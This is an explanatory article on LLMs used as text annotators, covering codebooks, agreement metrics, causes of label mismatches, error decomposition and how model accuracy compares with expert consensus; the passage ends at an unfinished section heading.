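# Where LLM annotators fall short of human experts, and how to design annotation pipelines around their errors

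## Labels, codebooks and ways to score an annotator

Text annotation means assigning labels to pieces of text according to written rules. A political scientist may need to know which of 50,000 speeches attack an opponent, and a company that sells a chatbot may need to know which of two answers is better. An annotator labels each item, which can be a single sentence or a whole conversation. The labels serve as research data, as training data for models, or as scores for a model's output. People did most of this work by hand until late 2022. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, have since taken over much of it. An LLM prompted to assign labels is called an LLM annotator.

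The codebook is the written set of definitions, rules and examples that determine when each label applies. With a good codebook, two annotators who have never met should give the same item the same label.

### One item from codebook to label

Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, work through a small case from education research. Students talk each week to a scripted chatbot that asks them to set a study goal, and the researcher wants to measure how specific each goal is. Gabrielle Martins van Jaarsveld, who studies self-regulated learning, wrote the codebook, which has three scores. A goal gets a 0 if it is very broad and the student explains nothing, as in "Prepare for the tutorial." It gets a 1 if the student explains some terms but leaves others vague, for instance by promising to read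 "all the materials" for Friday's tutorial. A goal of reading all five articles on the course page gets a 2.

In one item, a student writes, "I would like to catch up on my geography reading". When the chatbot asks for detail, the student adds that this means either reading the book for last week and this week or making notes from a friend's notes, and that the number of pages written per day will show progress. The student specifies the book and the notes but doesn't say how many pages or by when. The LLM annotator scored this conversation 1 and gave similar reasoning in a few sentences.

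It did less well elsewhere, matching the experts' scores on three of ten conversations and scoring the other seven one point too high. Its written reasons helped to locate the fault. It had described one goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", so it was counting measurability and actionability, which the codebook keeps separate from specificity. The prompt for that run named the 0-to-2 scale but didn't define each score. After several rounds of revision, Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement explained below, rose from 0.22 to 0.89. Ten conversations are too few to measure much, and Fang and colleagues warn that a prompt will look better on the items its author tuned it on than on new ones. Their code uses Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, so the example illustrates the method but is little guide to what current models can do.

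### Who assigns the labels, and where the reference label comes from

Crowd workers take on short paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), with no training beyond the instructions. Employers can filter them. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, admitted only US workers with Amazon's "Master" status and an approval rate above 90%. Filtering does not replace training, however. Trained coders are usually students or research assistants whom a project has taught to use its codebook. Domain experts have professional knowledge of the subject. This literature uses "expert" loosely; below, it means someone with both domain training and training on the codebook.

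Specialists can agree with each other far more often than crowd workers do. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave the same codebooks to crowd workers, 13 LLMs and five political scientists with doctorates in the relevant areas. The annotators answered yes/no questions, such as whether a World Bank loan condition concerned fiscal policy. On the texts that the LLMs agreed about most, two specialists gave the same label 93% of the time, a crowd worker and a specialist 68%, and two crowd workers 60%, compared with 50% expected from coin flips. The sample was small (20 texts for each of two tasks, half of them easy), and the specialists' agreement with each other fell to 60% on the harder half, which suggests that expert labels can also be in doubt.

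Scoring an annotator requires a reference label, the label that counts as right in the test. The standard method is to have two or more experts label each item independently and then settle their differences, a step called adjudication. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-scale case in which two veteran mathematics teachers with doctorates in the learning sciences labelled what tutors do in online lessons. The codebook has 29 labels, such as giving a hint or praising an outcome, plus "None". Every week for six months, the two experts labelled new messages separately, compared their answers, talked until they agreed, and revised the codebook. They put aside for later any cases they could not resolve. In the early phase, which produced 825 final labels, they had at first disagreed on 336 messages, about four in ten.

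Other projects settle disagreements between coders by letting a third person decide or by taking a majority vote. Gilardi and colleagues instead scored annotators only on the texts where both trained coders had agreed. This takes little extra work, but it makes the test easier because difficult texts are the most likely to be excluded.

### What an LLM annotator receives and returns

Each request that He and colleagues sent to their models contains the codebook, the conversation so far, and the one message to label. Each codebook entry explains the label and gives clear examples, borderline cases that do and don't qualify, and examples of what the label excludes. The model returns a label, two to four sentences of reasoning (the rationale), and an uncertainty level of low, medium or high.

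Turning a codebook into such a request is tedious, and details get lost on the way. *CALICO* (2026) presents software that assembles the labels, definitions, examples and output rules into a prompt that experts can read and edit before the run. It also includes details that people easily forget, such as the option to give no label and any rule that makes one label available only after another. When a codebook is long, a search step can select the entries relevant to each document, but it can miss the right one. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B labels reports of political violence with a twelve-class codebook, and a search step picks at most nine entries for each document. The right entry was among them for about 97% of documents. For the other 3%, the model had to choose a label without seeing the definition of the correct one. The model's rationale has a fixed form, which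 makes it easier to check. It gives one sentence for the chosen class and one that names the strongest competitor and the part of the codebook that rules it out.

A model can state its confidence in a label as a word or a number. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) uses a second request that repeats the model's label and asks how likely it is to be correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the labels it rates at 0.9 are correct. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), calibration varies with the model, the task and the wording of the prompt, so a stated 0.9 should be checked before anyone relies on it.

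### Scoring an annotator against the reference

Suppose experts have given each of 1,000 messages a yes/no reference label for "contains a threat", and they labelled 100 of them yes. A model flags 150 messages, including 80 of those 100.

| | Reference: threat | Reference: no threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 80 (true positives, TP) | 70 (false positives, FP) | 150 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 830 (true negatives, TN) | 850 |
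| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the usual scores come from these four cells.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 910 / 1,000 = 91% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 150 = 53% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.64 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | (0.91 − 0.78) / 0.22 = 0.59 |
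| Estimated prevalence | (TP + FP) / all items | 15% (reference: 10%) |

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model and the reference agree. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are threats, and recall is the share of threats that the model flagged. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. If 10% of messages are threats, a model that flags every message has 100% recall and 10% precision. The average of the two is 55%, but F1 is only 18%.

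Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The model flags 15% of messages and the reference flags 10%. Two annotators labeling at random at those rates would both say yes on 1.5% of messages (0.15 × 0.10) and both say no on 76.5% (0.85 × 0.90), so they would agree 78% of the time. The model and the reference agree on 91% of messages, which is 13 points above chance out of a possible 22, so kappa is 13/22, or 0.59.

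The 91% accuracy is the figure most likely to appear in an abstract, but it is nearly worthless here, because an annotator that always answered "no threat" would score 90%, with zero recall and a kappa of zero. The problem gets worse as the label gets rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages were threats, and the model still found 80% of threats and wrongly flagged about 8% of harmless messages, it would find 8 threats and raise about 77 false alarms. Accuracy would rise to 92%, while precision would drop to 9% and kappa to 0.15.

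The same happens with real data. In two of the 14 political science tasks that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, three doctoral students agreed with one another at similar rates, on 88% of texts in a task about fiscal policy and 90% in one about commercial issues. But Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the first task and 0.37 for the second. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It serves the same purpose as kappa but also handles more than two annotators, missing labels and ordered scores. These figures imply that roughly a third of the fiscal-policy labels were positive, against under a tenth in the other task, which accounts for the gap in alpha. When a category is this rare, changing one label in a sample of 100 texts can move a chance-corrected score such as alpha a long way.

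The last row of the table matters most to a researcher who wants to report how common threats are. The model's count is 50% higher than the true count. This error equals false positives minus false negatives (70 − 20 = 50 messages), so a model that makes more mistakes in total can still give a better count if its false positives and false negatives are closer in number. Researchers can use a random sample of expert labels to correct the estimate.

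For codebooks with many labels, researchers compute F1 for each label and then take either the plain mean (macro F1) or a mean weighted by how often each label occurs (weighted F1). Weighted F1 can hide failure on rare labels, much as accuracy does.

An item can have several correct labels. A tutor who writes "Yes, correct, now try the next one" confirms an answer and prompts an action. Jaccard similarity scores the model's labels against the experts' by dividing the number of labels in both sets by the number in either. If the experts recorded both labels and the model only the first, the score is 1/2. If the model returned both and added a wrong third, the score is 2/3. A dataset's score is the average over its items. In the tutoring study, 6.1% of the test messages had more than one expert label, and He and colleagues used the first one recorded as the reference, so a model that returned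 the second was marked wrong.

These scores don't establish whether a model can replace a human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that nobody has established whether an F1 of 0.6, for example, is sufficient. A score against human labels also has human performance as its ceiling, so it cannot show that a model is better than the people who made the labels. They propose comparing the LLM with at least three human annotators on 50 to 100 items and estimating how often its label is as good as or better than that of a randomly chosen member of the group, for example by being closer to the majority. This seems more useful for choosing between an LLM and human annotators. But the result depends on who is in the group, so passing the test against crowd workers is not evidence that a model can replace experts.

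### From crowd workers to experts

Early studies almost all compared LLMs with crowd workers. In spring 2023 Gilardi and colleagues ran gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 6,183 tweets and news articles, and found its accuracy about 25 percentage points above that of MTurk workers, at roughly a thirtieth of the price. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) lists similar results from the same year, including one in which GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one yes/no task and matched them on two others. Accuracy in the ChatGPT study meant agreement with trained political science students, so ChatGPT could outscore the crowd workers but not the students, and on the yes/no relevance tasks it agreed with the students only 59% to 83% of the time. ChatGPT did exceed the students on agreement between two annotators of the same kind (91% to 97%,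 against 79%), but its two "annotators" were two runs of one model, which can repeat the same mistake every time. By 2025 the comparison had shifted to experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the full annotation guidelines and tested them against expert labels in finance, law and biomedicine. They left out crowd workers, who might not be able to label such material well. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a case study of evaluative language, still recommends checking for every new task whether an LLM does better than trained non-experts.

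## What counts as a wrong label

Accuracy, F1 and kappa all count mismatches with a reference label, but a mismatch doesn't prove that the LLM is wrong. Nakamura and colleagues list three possible reasons for a mismatch: the LLM is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the text and the coding rule allow more than one answer. The third can happen because the text is unclear or because people define the concept differently. Counting those two causes separately gives four explanations, which are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies.

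### Four explanations for a mismatch

**The model made a mistake.** This is easiest to prove when a model contradicts itself. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) asked three models to label news reports under competing definitions of assassination. One was the Global Terrorism Database's definition, and another restricted it to attacks in which the target died, so any report that meets the restricted definition also meets the full one. Yet of the reports that the models labelled as assassinations under the restricted definition, they did not label between 4.5% and 9.6% as assassinations under the full one. At least one of the two labels on each of those reports is wrong, whatever an expert would say about the report.

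**The expert made a mistake.** In *RadOnc-GPT*, Holmes, Hao and colleagues (2025) built an agent on GPT-4o that reads cancer patients' records and labels what happened after treatment. They compared its labels with those people had assigned from the charts. In two prostate cancer cases, an oncologist who examined the disagreement found that the chart reviewers had missed a small recurrence in the lymph nodes.

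**The item is ambiguous.** Suppose annotators must decide whether "Oh, that's just perfect" is offensive. The sentence may be sincere or sarcastic, and without context a careful annotator could say yes one day and no the next. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of an item that nobody can label consistently, even by their own standards.

**The annotators define the concept differently.** The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, would have counted a hospital picket by nurses striking over staffing and pay as a protest under its 2021 rules. Its 2024 rules exclude labour strikes and the pickets of striking workers. When Mamaev and colleagues gave their three models a report of such a picket, all three counted it under the 2021 rules and excluded it under the 2024 rules. The report is clear, but a coder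 trained on the 2021 edition and a model prompted with the 2024 edition would disagree about it, and both would be right by their own codebook.

Sometimes a model answers a slightly different question from the one in the prompt. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. With reasoning switched on, the models tended to judge whether the comment met a general standard of toxicity, which could make their estimates of the group's view worse. Amin and colleagues call this criterion drift.

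### What a second look finds

The labels alone rarely show which explanation applies, so someone has to review them. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a procedure for this. Four annotators decided whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same four people reviewed all 1,933 labels with their reasons, including their own, and said whether each made sense, without seeing who had written it. A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepts their own reason.

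One annotator made a clear mistake on an item whose first sentence says that, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia, "they made little effort" to convert local people to Christianity. The annotator marked this sentence as implying that the Jesuit presence had helped to convert people, and gave a reason unrelated to the text. All four annotators later rejected that label, including the one who had assigned it.

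Another item is harder to classify. The first sentence says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because the lowest price doesn't determine the highest. One chose "contradicts" and later withdrew it, but two of the other three annotators found the reason for it acceptable. "Contradicts" is therefore an error under the study's rule, but a valid second label by a majority vote of the other annotators.

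Overall, the annotators accepted 89% of their own reasons. Of the 878 distinct labels on the 500 items, 129 were errors. Removing them left an average of 1.5 labels per item and raised Krippendorff's alpha only from 0.35 to 0.50, so much of the disagreement did not come from errors in this sense. Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so ordinary data should contain fewer errors and less disagreement.

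Chew and colleagues reanalysed the same labels with a statistical model that separates item difficulty, each annotator's stable habits, temporary lapses such as tiredness, and each annotator's own interpretation of the concept. When an error meant disagreeing with the consensus label, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error (an error rate of roughly 35% instead of 6%). But the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items when an error meant a label that the annotator later didn't stand by. People disagreed with the consensus on these items but still meant what they had said. The ninefold figure needs some caution because Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items from patterns in the same annotations.

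Reviewing only the mismatches between a model and the reference takes less work. Holmes and colleagues had an LLM agent label complex outcomes for 395 patients, and it disagreed with the reference on 48. Oncologists attributed 30 of these mismatches to the reference and 13 to the agent, and could not decide the other five. Most of the reference errors (25) came from one task, detecting bone damage in the jaw after radiotherapy, and the main cause was outdated or incorrect documentation. Measured against the reference, the agent's error rate was 12%, but its confirmed errors amount to 3%. The true rate could be higher, because reviewing mismatches cannot uncover cases where the agent and the reference agree on a wrong label. Only one oncologist reviewed each dataset, using the agent's written reasoning, which may have biased the review in the agent's favour.

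A blind review avoids that last problem because the reviewer does not know which label came from the model. *TalkTag* (2026), a paper on grammatical errors in transcribed speech, reports a blind review of 44 cases where the model's label differed from the manual one. The reviewers found both labels acceptable in 20 cases and preferred the model's in five more, so over half of the apparent model errors were acceptable.

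The reviewers may disagree with each other, though. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three experts examined 101 texts on which GPT-4 and the original annotators had named different distorted patterns of thinking. Judging blind, each expert preferred each source about half the time, but they often made different choices on the same text. Kappa was 0.44 for one pair of experts and only 0.16 and 0.11 for the other two pairs. A review by only one of them would not have revealed this disagreement. The study concluded that the review could neither confirm nor refute either set of labels.

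### Dividing the error between the task and the model

Reviewing every mismatch takes expert time. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shortcut for ordered scales, such as a rating from 1 to 4. The first step is to separate errors by size. If the reference label is 3, a label of 4 is a near miss (one level away) and a label of 1 is a distant error (two or more levels away). Near misses usually come from an unclear boundary between two levels. Distant errors suggest that the annotator has misunderstood the concept, and they do more damage to later analysis.

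They then estimate how much of each kind of error comes from the task itself. Two people who did not help to create the reference labels annotate a small sample, using the same instructions as the model. If people with relevant training also stray from the reference, the argument goes, then part of the model's error reflects the difficulty of the task. With *m* for the model's error rate and *h* for the human rate, the formulas are:

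task-driven error = *h* / (*h* + *m*) × *m*

model-specific error = *m* − task-driven error

The calculation is separate for near misses and distant errors. Suppose the model makes near misses on 20% of items and the human annotators on 10%. The task-driven share is 10/(10 + 20), or one third, so 6.7 of the model's 20 percentage points are attributed to the task and the other 13.3 to the model.

It is worth trying other values before relying on the formula.

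| Model error (*m*) | Human error (*h*) | Assigned to the task | Assigned to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 6.7 points | 13.3 points |
| 20% | 20% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 5% | 20% | 4 points | 1 point |
| 40% | 10% | 8 points | 32 points |
| 30% | 10% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |

If the model and the humans have the same error rate, the formula attributes half of the model's error to the task, though one might expect it to attribute all of it. Even when the model's error rate is a quarter of the humans', the formula still attributes some of the error to the model. Xu and colleagues present the formula as a way of dividing probability and don't derive it from a model of how errors arise, so it is best read as a convention.

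The formula also doesn't account for which items people and models get wrong. If the humans got a tenth of the items wrong and the model got a fifth wrong, with no overlap, the result for the task would still be 6.7 points.

#### The four educational tasks

Xu and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets, giving the models 150 items from each. Two graduate students in education did the human test.

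| Dataset | What the annotator judges | Levels | Alpha between the two students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | The kind of thinking a learning objective requires | 6 | 0.87 |
| MathDial | The teaching move a tutor makes | 4 | 0.71 |
| Uptake | How far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said | 3 | 0.63 |
| GUG | How grammatical a language learner's sentence is | 4 | 0.60 |

GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. Nearly all of the improvement came from lower model-specific error, while task-driven error changed by less than one percentage point on each task. Changes to the prompt had a similar effect. Xu and colleagues take this as support for their method, and suggest that a quick test with a small model can show how much room a task leaves for improvement.

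However, much of this result follows from the formula itself. In the last two rows of the table of trial values, the model's error rate falls from 40% to 30% while the human rate stays at 10%. The task-driven part falls by 0.5 points and the model-specific part by 9.5 points. Whenever the model errs much more often than the humans, the formula assigns nearly all of any improvement to the model-specific part. The stability of task-driven error is therefore weak evidence that it measures a real property of the task.

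Comparing near misses with distant errors is more useful, at least in principle. Near misses made up most of the students' errors on Uptake, and 200 labelled examples improved the models' accuracy there considerably. On MathDial, where the students were most accurate but their errors were mainly distant, better prompts hardly helped. Xu and colleagues recommend adding examples near the boundary when near misses dominate, and rewriting the concept's definition when distant errors do. The advice is sensible, but it rests on four tasks whose scales differ in length. An annotator who chose wrong levels at random would make distant errors in one third of cases on a three-level scale and in two thirds on a six-level scale. Uptake's high share of near misses may therefore be partly due to its having only three levels. Distance also means less when the levels have no obvious order, as with teaching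 moves.

The human sample was small too. The students labelled 40 items per task, and the main results use 20 of them. With two annotators per item, that gives 40 labels, so a human error rate of 10% means four wrong labels. If we treat the 40 labels as independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. For a model with 20% error, the part of that error assigned to the task would then range from about 3 to 11 percentage points.

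#### Do people and models fail on the same items?

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether models and people have trouble with the same texts. For each pair of their three doctoral students, they called a text clear if the two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, then compared 13 LLMs with the third student. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, the models matched the third student on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%.

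Models do have more trouble with texts that divide people, which supports the basic idea behind the decomposition. But clear texts are much more common. In the seven studies with better agreement, two students agreed on about 87% of texts on average. Combining these averages suggests that roughly two thirds of the mismatches fell on texts that two people had labelled the same way. Some of these mismatches will be slips by the third student, and others will be mistakes by the models. Human disagreement is a useful warning about an item, but it can't explain most of the mismatches.

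Disagreement also does not prove that an item is ambiguous. A difficult item can have one right answer that many people miss, and its disagreement rate alone will look the same as an ambiguous item's. The students in this study had no training on the codebooks and did not discuss difficult cases. Nakamura and colleagues expect that a trained team would agree more often.

A text can also seem ambiguous because the instructions are unclear. On one of the 14 tasks, deciding whether a text concerns an adversary's domestic politics, alpha among the three students was only about 0.27. Nakamura and colleagues then wrote clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha on the same texts rose to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed better with the students, although two small older ones, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer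 instructions. Rewriting the codebook may therefore prevent some errors that Xu and colleagues' method attributes to the task.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that all of this assumes the reference label is right. If the reference is wrong and the model is right, the decomposition still records an error and divides it between the task and the model.

### A blind comparison of human and model labels

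*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) did not assume that the human label was right. After three rounds of practice and discussion, three trained coders, two of them with graduate degrees in education, labelled 2,560 messages from educators on an AI platform for schools. The codebook has 72 codes for what an educator is trying to do, and messages get about two codes each on average. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o labelled the same messages with the same codebook.

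The models did badly by the usual standard. On about 285 messages that all three coders had labelled, the average overlap (Jaccard similarity) was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model.

An independent expert then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing where either came from. The expert had a doctorate in education and had taught in schools, and could prefer one set, accept both or reject both. In 555 of the pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The expert preferred one set in 515 of these and chose the human set 265 times, or 51.5% (95% confidence interval 47.0% to 55.9%). This result is compatible with a small preference in either direction, but hard to reconcile with the large deficit that the overlap scores seemed to show.

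The average also depends on which models were included. The verifier preferred Claude Opus to the human coder in 58.8% of decided pairs, Gemini Flash in 57.8% and GPT-5.5 in 49.1%. The rates were lower for GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 (39.8%), and Claude Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model (37.3%). Without these two, the human coders would have won 139 of 310 comparisons, or 45%.

The overlap was low even though the verifier rated both sources equally well, possibly because the coders had settled many borderline cases together during training. The models received the codebook, including descriptions the coders had written, but were not part of those discussions. People who share unwritten conventions will agree with each other more often, even if an outsider would choose different ones.

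#### Four patterns across the codes

Liu and colleagues also looked at codes that appeared in only one of the two sets. For each code, they calculated how often the verifier agreed with the source that had applied it, separately for people and models, and found four patterns.

| Pattern | Example code | Overlap | Verifier sided with a human who applied it | Verifier sided with a model that applied it |
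|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and models agree, and the verifier favours neither | Special Education (IEP) | 0.53, human–model | 64% | 64% |
| People agree with each other, but the verifier prefers the models | ELA Skills Development | 0.48, human–human | 30% | 61% |
| People and models rarely agree, and the verifier prefers the models | Inquiry and Deep Questions | 0.15, human–model | 23% | 65% |
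| People and models rarely agree, and the verifier prefers people | Tiered Scaffolding | Low, human–model | 86% | 27% |

An IEP is an individual education plan for a student with a disability. Messages about IEPs tend to use recognisable terms, so it makes sense that the two sources often agree and that neither has an advantage when they don't.

The code for English language arts (ELA) skills is the most troubling case for relying on agreement between experts. The coders were fairly consistent with each other, but the verifier thought they applied the code too narrowly. If the verifier is right, a model would lose points for applying the code properly, and adding more coders with the same training wouldn't reveal the problem.

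For inquiry and deep questions, the models applied the code where people had left it out, and the verifier usually thought the models were right, so the low agreement came from human omissions. For tiered scaffolding, which means support adjusted to students at different levels, the low agreement looks like model error. The models applied this code too freely. Educators seldom name the technique, so annotators have to infer it from the request.

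The evidence for individual codes is thin. Half the codes had 18 or fewer disputed pairs, and with more than 70 codes, some large gaps will appear by chance. The verifier also chose between whole sets of codes, so a code could gain or lose support because of the others in its set. With two codes per message on average, this could matter quite a lot.

The larger limit is that the study used one verifier and one codebook. Another expert might have sided with the coders' narrower reading of English language arts. The verifier's personal view of where particular codes apply could explain much of the pattern, although the verifier did not simply prefer fuller labels and ruled against the models on tiered scaffolding for being too generous. The three experts on distorted thinking would have given quite different verdicts on individual texts. Liu and colleagues accept this limit and say their results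 show that agreement and quality can diverge, not that human coding is generally wrong. Any other project would need to retest the specific codes and the division of work that the study bases on them.

### How the definition changes the label

Two annotators who follow different definitions will disagree on some labels even if neither makes a mistake. To measure how often this happens, Mamaev and colleagues collected 25 published definitions of six concepts: protest, assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the same texts under each definition of a concept, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. They could label a text "include", "exclude" or, if it lacked a fact the definition requires, "indeterminate".

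Definition sensitivity is the share of texts whose label differs between two definitions of a concept, averaged over all pairs of definitions. Models also react to wording, so Mamaev and colleagues rephrased some definitions without changing their rules and measured how many labels changed, which they call the paraphrase floor. The choice of definition matters to the extent that replacing a definition changes more labels than rewording it.

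For every concept and every model, a different definition changed more labels than a paraphrase did. For protest, a different definition changed 39.5% to 47.1% of labels, and a paraphrase changed 5.6% to 12.0%. For hate speech, a different definition changed only 2.9% to 5.0%, and a paraphrase 1.4% to 2.2%. But the models labeled at most 3.3% of the texts as hate speech under any definition, so there were few positive labels to disagree about, and the low figures don't show that scholars agree about hate speech.

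The highest figure, 61.0% for Sonnet on fake news, is misleading because it mostly reflects whether Sonnet chose "indeterminate" or "exclude" for a batch of texts. The texts were single-sentence claims, and some definitions depend on facts about the news outlet that a single sentence does not contain. Sonnet received up to 50 texts at a time and often gave them all the same label. When it labelled one batch again with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed from "indeterminate" to "exclude".

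The protest results are easier to interpret. Each model labelled the same 3,249 texts under five definitions, two of them from successive editions of one codebook.

| Source of the definition | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive | 9.1% | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| Mass Mobilization Protest Data | 11.4% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| Armed Conflict Location and Event Data | 29.7% | 22.4% | 54.4% |
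| Crowd Counting Consortium, 2024 | 61.3% | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Crowd Counting Consortium, 2021 | 68.6% | 66.1% | 72.0% |

The percentages are the shares of texts that each model counted as protests. The definitions rank in the same order for all three models, and the choice of definition generally matters more than the choice of model. Some of the differences result from a single clause in a definition. For example, about a dozen people gathered outside a high school to demand that a school board member resign. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data definition requires at least three participants, so all three models included the event. Mass Mobilization Protest Data requires at least 50, and all three excluded it, citing that number. Mamaev and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline events like this one, so an ordinary news sample would probably show smaller differences.

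Even moving from the 2021 to the 2024 edition of the same codebook, the Crowd Counting Consortium's, changed 9.7% of Gemma's labels, 13.0% of Qwen's and 20.3% of Sonnet's. Nearly all switches between "include" and "exclude" went in the direction of the new, stricter rules (264 against 10 for Gemma), which suggests that the models were applying the revision and not just reacting to new wording. A researcher who scored the new labels against reference labels based on the 2021 edition would count many of these changes as errors. Mamaev and colleagues did not compare the labels with expert ones, so the test can't show whether any individual label was correct.

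Definitions also differ in how much they require a text to report. With the Cross-National Time-Series definition, Gemma labeled 9.1% of the texts as protests and 63.2% as indeterminate. A project that needs a yes or no for every text has to decide how to count the indeterminate ones. The share of texts labeled as protests would be 9% if it counted them all as no, and 72% if it counted them all as yes.

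## How far LLM annotators fall short of trained experts

A model that matches an expert consensus on 68% of items seems to fall 32 points short of an expert. That would be true only if an expert working alone matched the consensus every time. Measuring the gap takes two scores:

gap = the model's agreement with the reference − an individual expert's agreement with the same reference

If an expert working alone reaches 85%, this model's gap is −17 points. If the expert reaches only 70%, it is −2 points.

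A study that reports only the model's score implies that an expert would score 100%, which can be misleading. Suppose each expert on a yes/no task is right 90% of the time, and experts make their mistakes independently. If three experts vote and the majority answer becomes the reference, the reference is right on 97.2% of items. A fourth, equally accurate expert will match it on 87.8% of items, and so will a model that is right 90% of the time. Compared with the implied 100%, the model looks 12 points worse than an expert, though the two are equally accurate. Each of the three voters would score 91% because their own votes help set the reference, so a fair comparison needs an expert who didn't vote.

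Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that how often individuals depart from the majority varies from task to task. In some fields, even people with professional training disagree widely. *BenGER*, a benchmark for German law (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), cites an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of grades came within a point of the answer's mean. Even an excellent model would look unreliable if it were compared with only one of these graders.

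### Accuracy on expert labels in finance, law and biomedicine

In August 2025, Tseng and colleagues tested LLMs on 200 items from each of five multiple-choice datasets whose creators had documented their guidelines and reported an expert consensus. Two datasets cover finance (REFinD and FOMC), two cover law (CUAD and FoDS) and one covers biomedicine (CODA-19). The table gives the percentage of items on which each model matched the consensus when asked directly for a label.

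| Dataset | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAD | 83.5 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 86.5 |
| CODA-19 | 63.5 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 79.5 |
| FOMC | 63.0 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 71.5 |
| REFinD | 64.0 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 59.0 |
| FoDS | 47.0 | 43.0 | 44.5 | 47.0 |
| Average | 64.2 | 65.3 | 67.8 | 68.7 |

Scores depended more on the task than on the model. The four models' averages were within five points of each other, but every model scored about 40 points higher on CUAD, which consists of contract clauses, than on FoDS, where the task is to identify the role a section of a court opinion plays. CODA-19 was the exception, where the strongest model scored 16 points higher than the weakest.

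Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered all four averages, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Tseng and colleagues tried two further techniques on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Taking the majority of five reasoned answers raised the models' averages by 0.7 and 0.2 points respectively, and having each model criticise and revise its own draft lowered them by 1.4 and 0.3. These changes are too small to prove that reasoning does harm, because one point on a single dataset is two items, and a score of 68% on 200 items has a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way. But the results rule out the large gains that the same techniques had brought on other kinds of problem.

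Models trained to reason at length did slightly better. Tseng and colleagues made four comparisons between these models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the best of the other models. Only the comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the best step-by-step results showed statistically significant differences, and only on two of the five datasets. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the models may misread specialised guidelines, in which case more reasoning would build on the misreading. Alternatively, the experts may have relied on unwritten conventions, which reasoning could not recover.

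Tseng and colleagues did not score any individual expert. They chose not to recruit new annotators because the original ones were highly qualified and selected, and they thought newcomers would make the comparison unfair. The study therefore measures how far models fall short of the expert consensus, but not how far a single expert would. Its conclusion that models lag notably behind human experts is probably right for FoDS, since an expert as weak as the models would have to disagree with the consensus on more than half the items. On CUAD, where the models reached about 85%, an expert working alone might do much better or hardly better.

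### A third expert against six models

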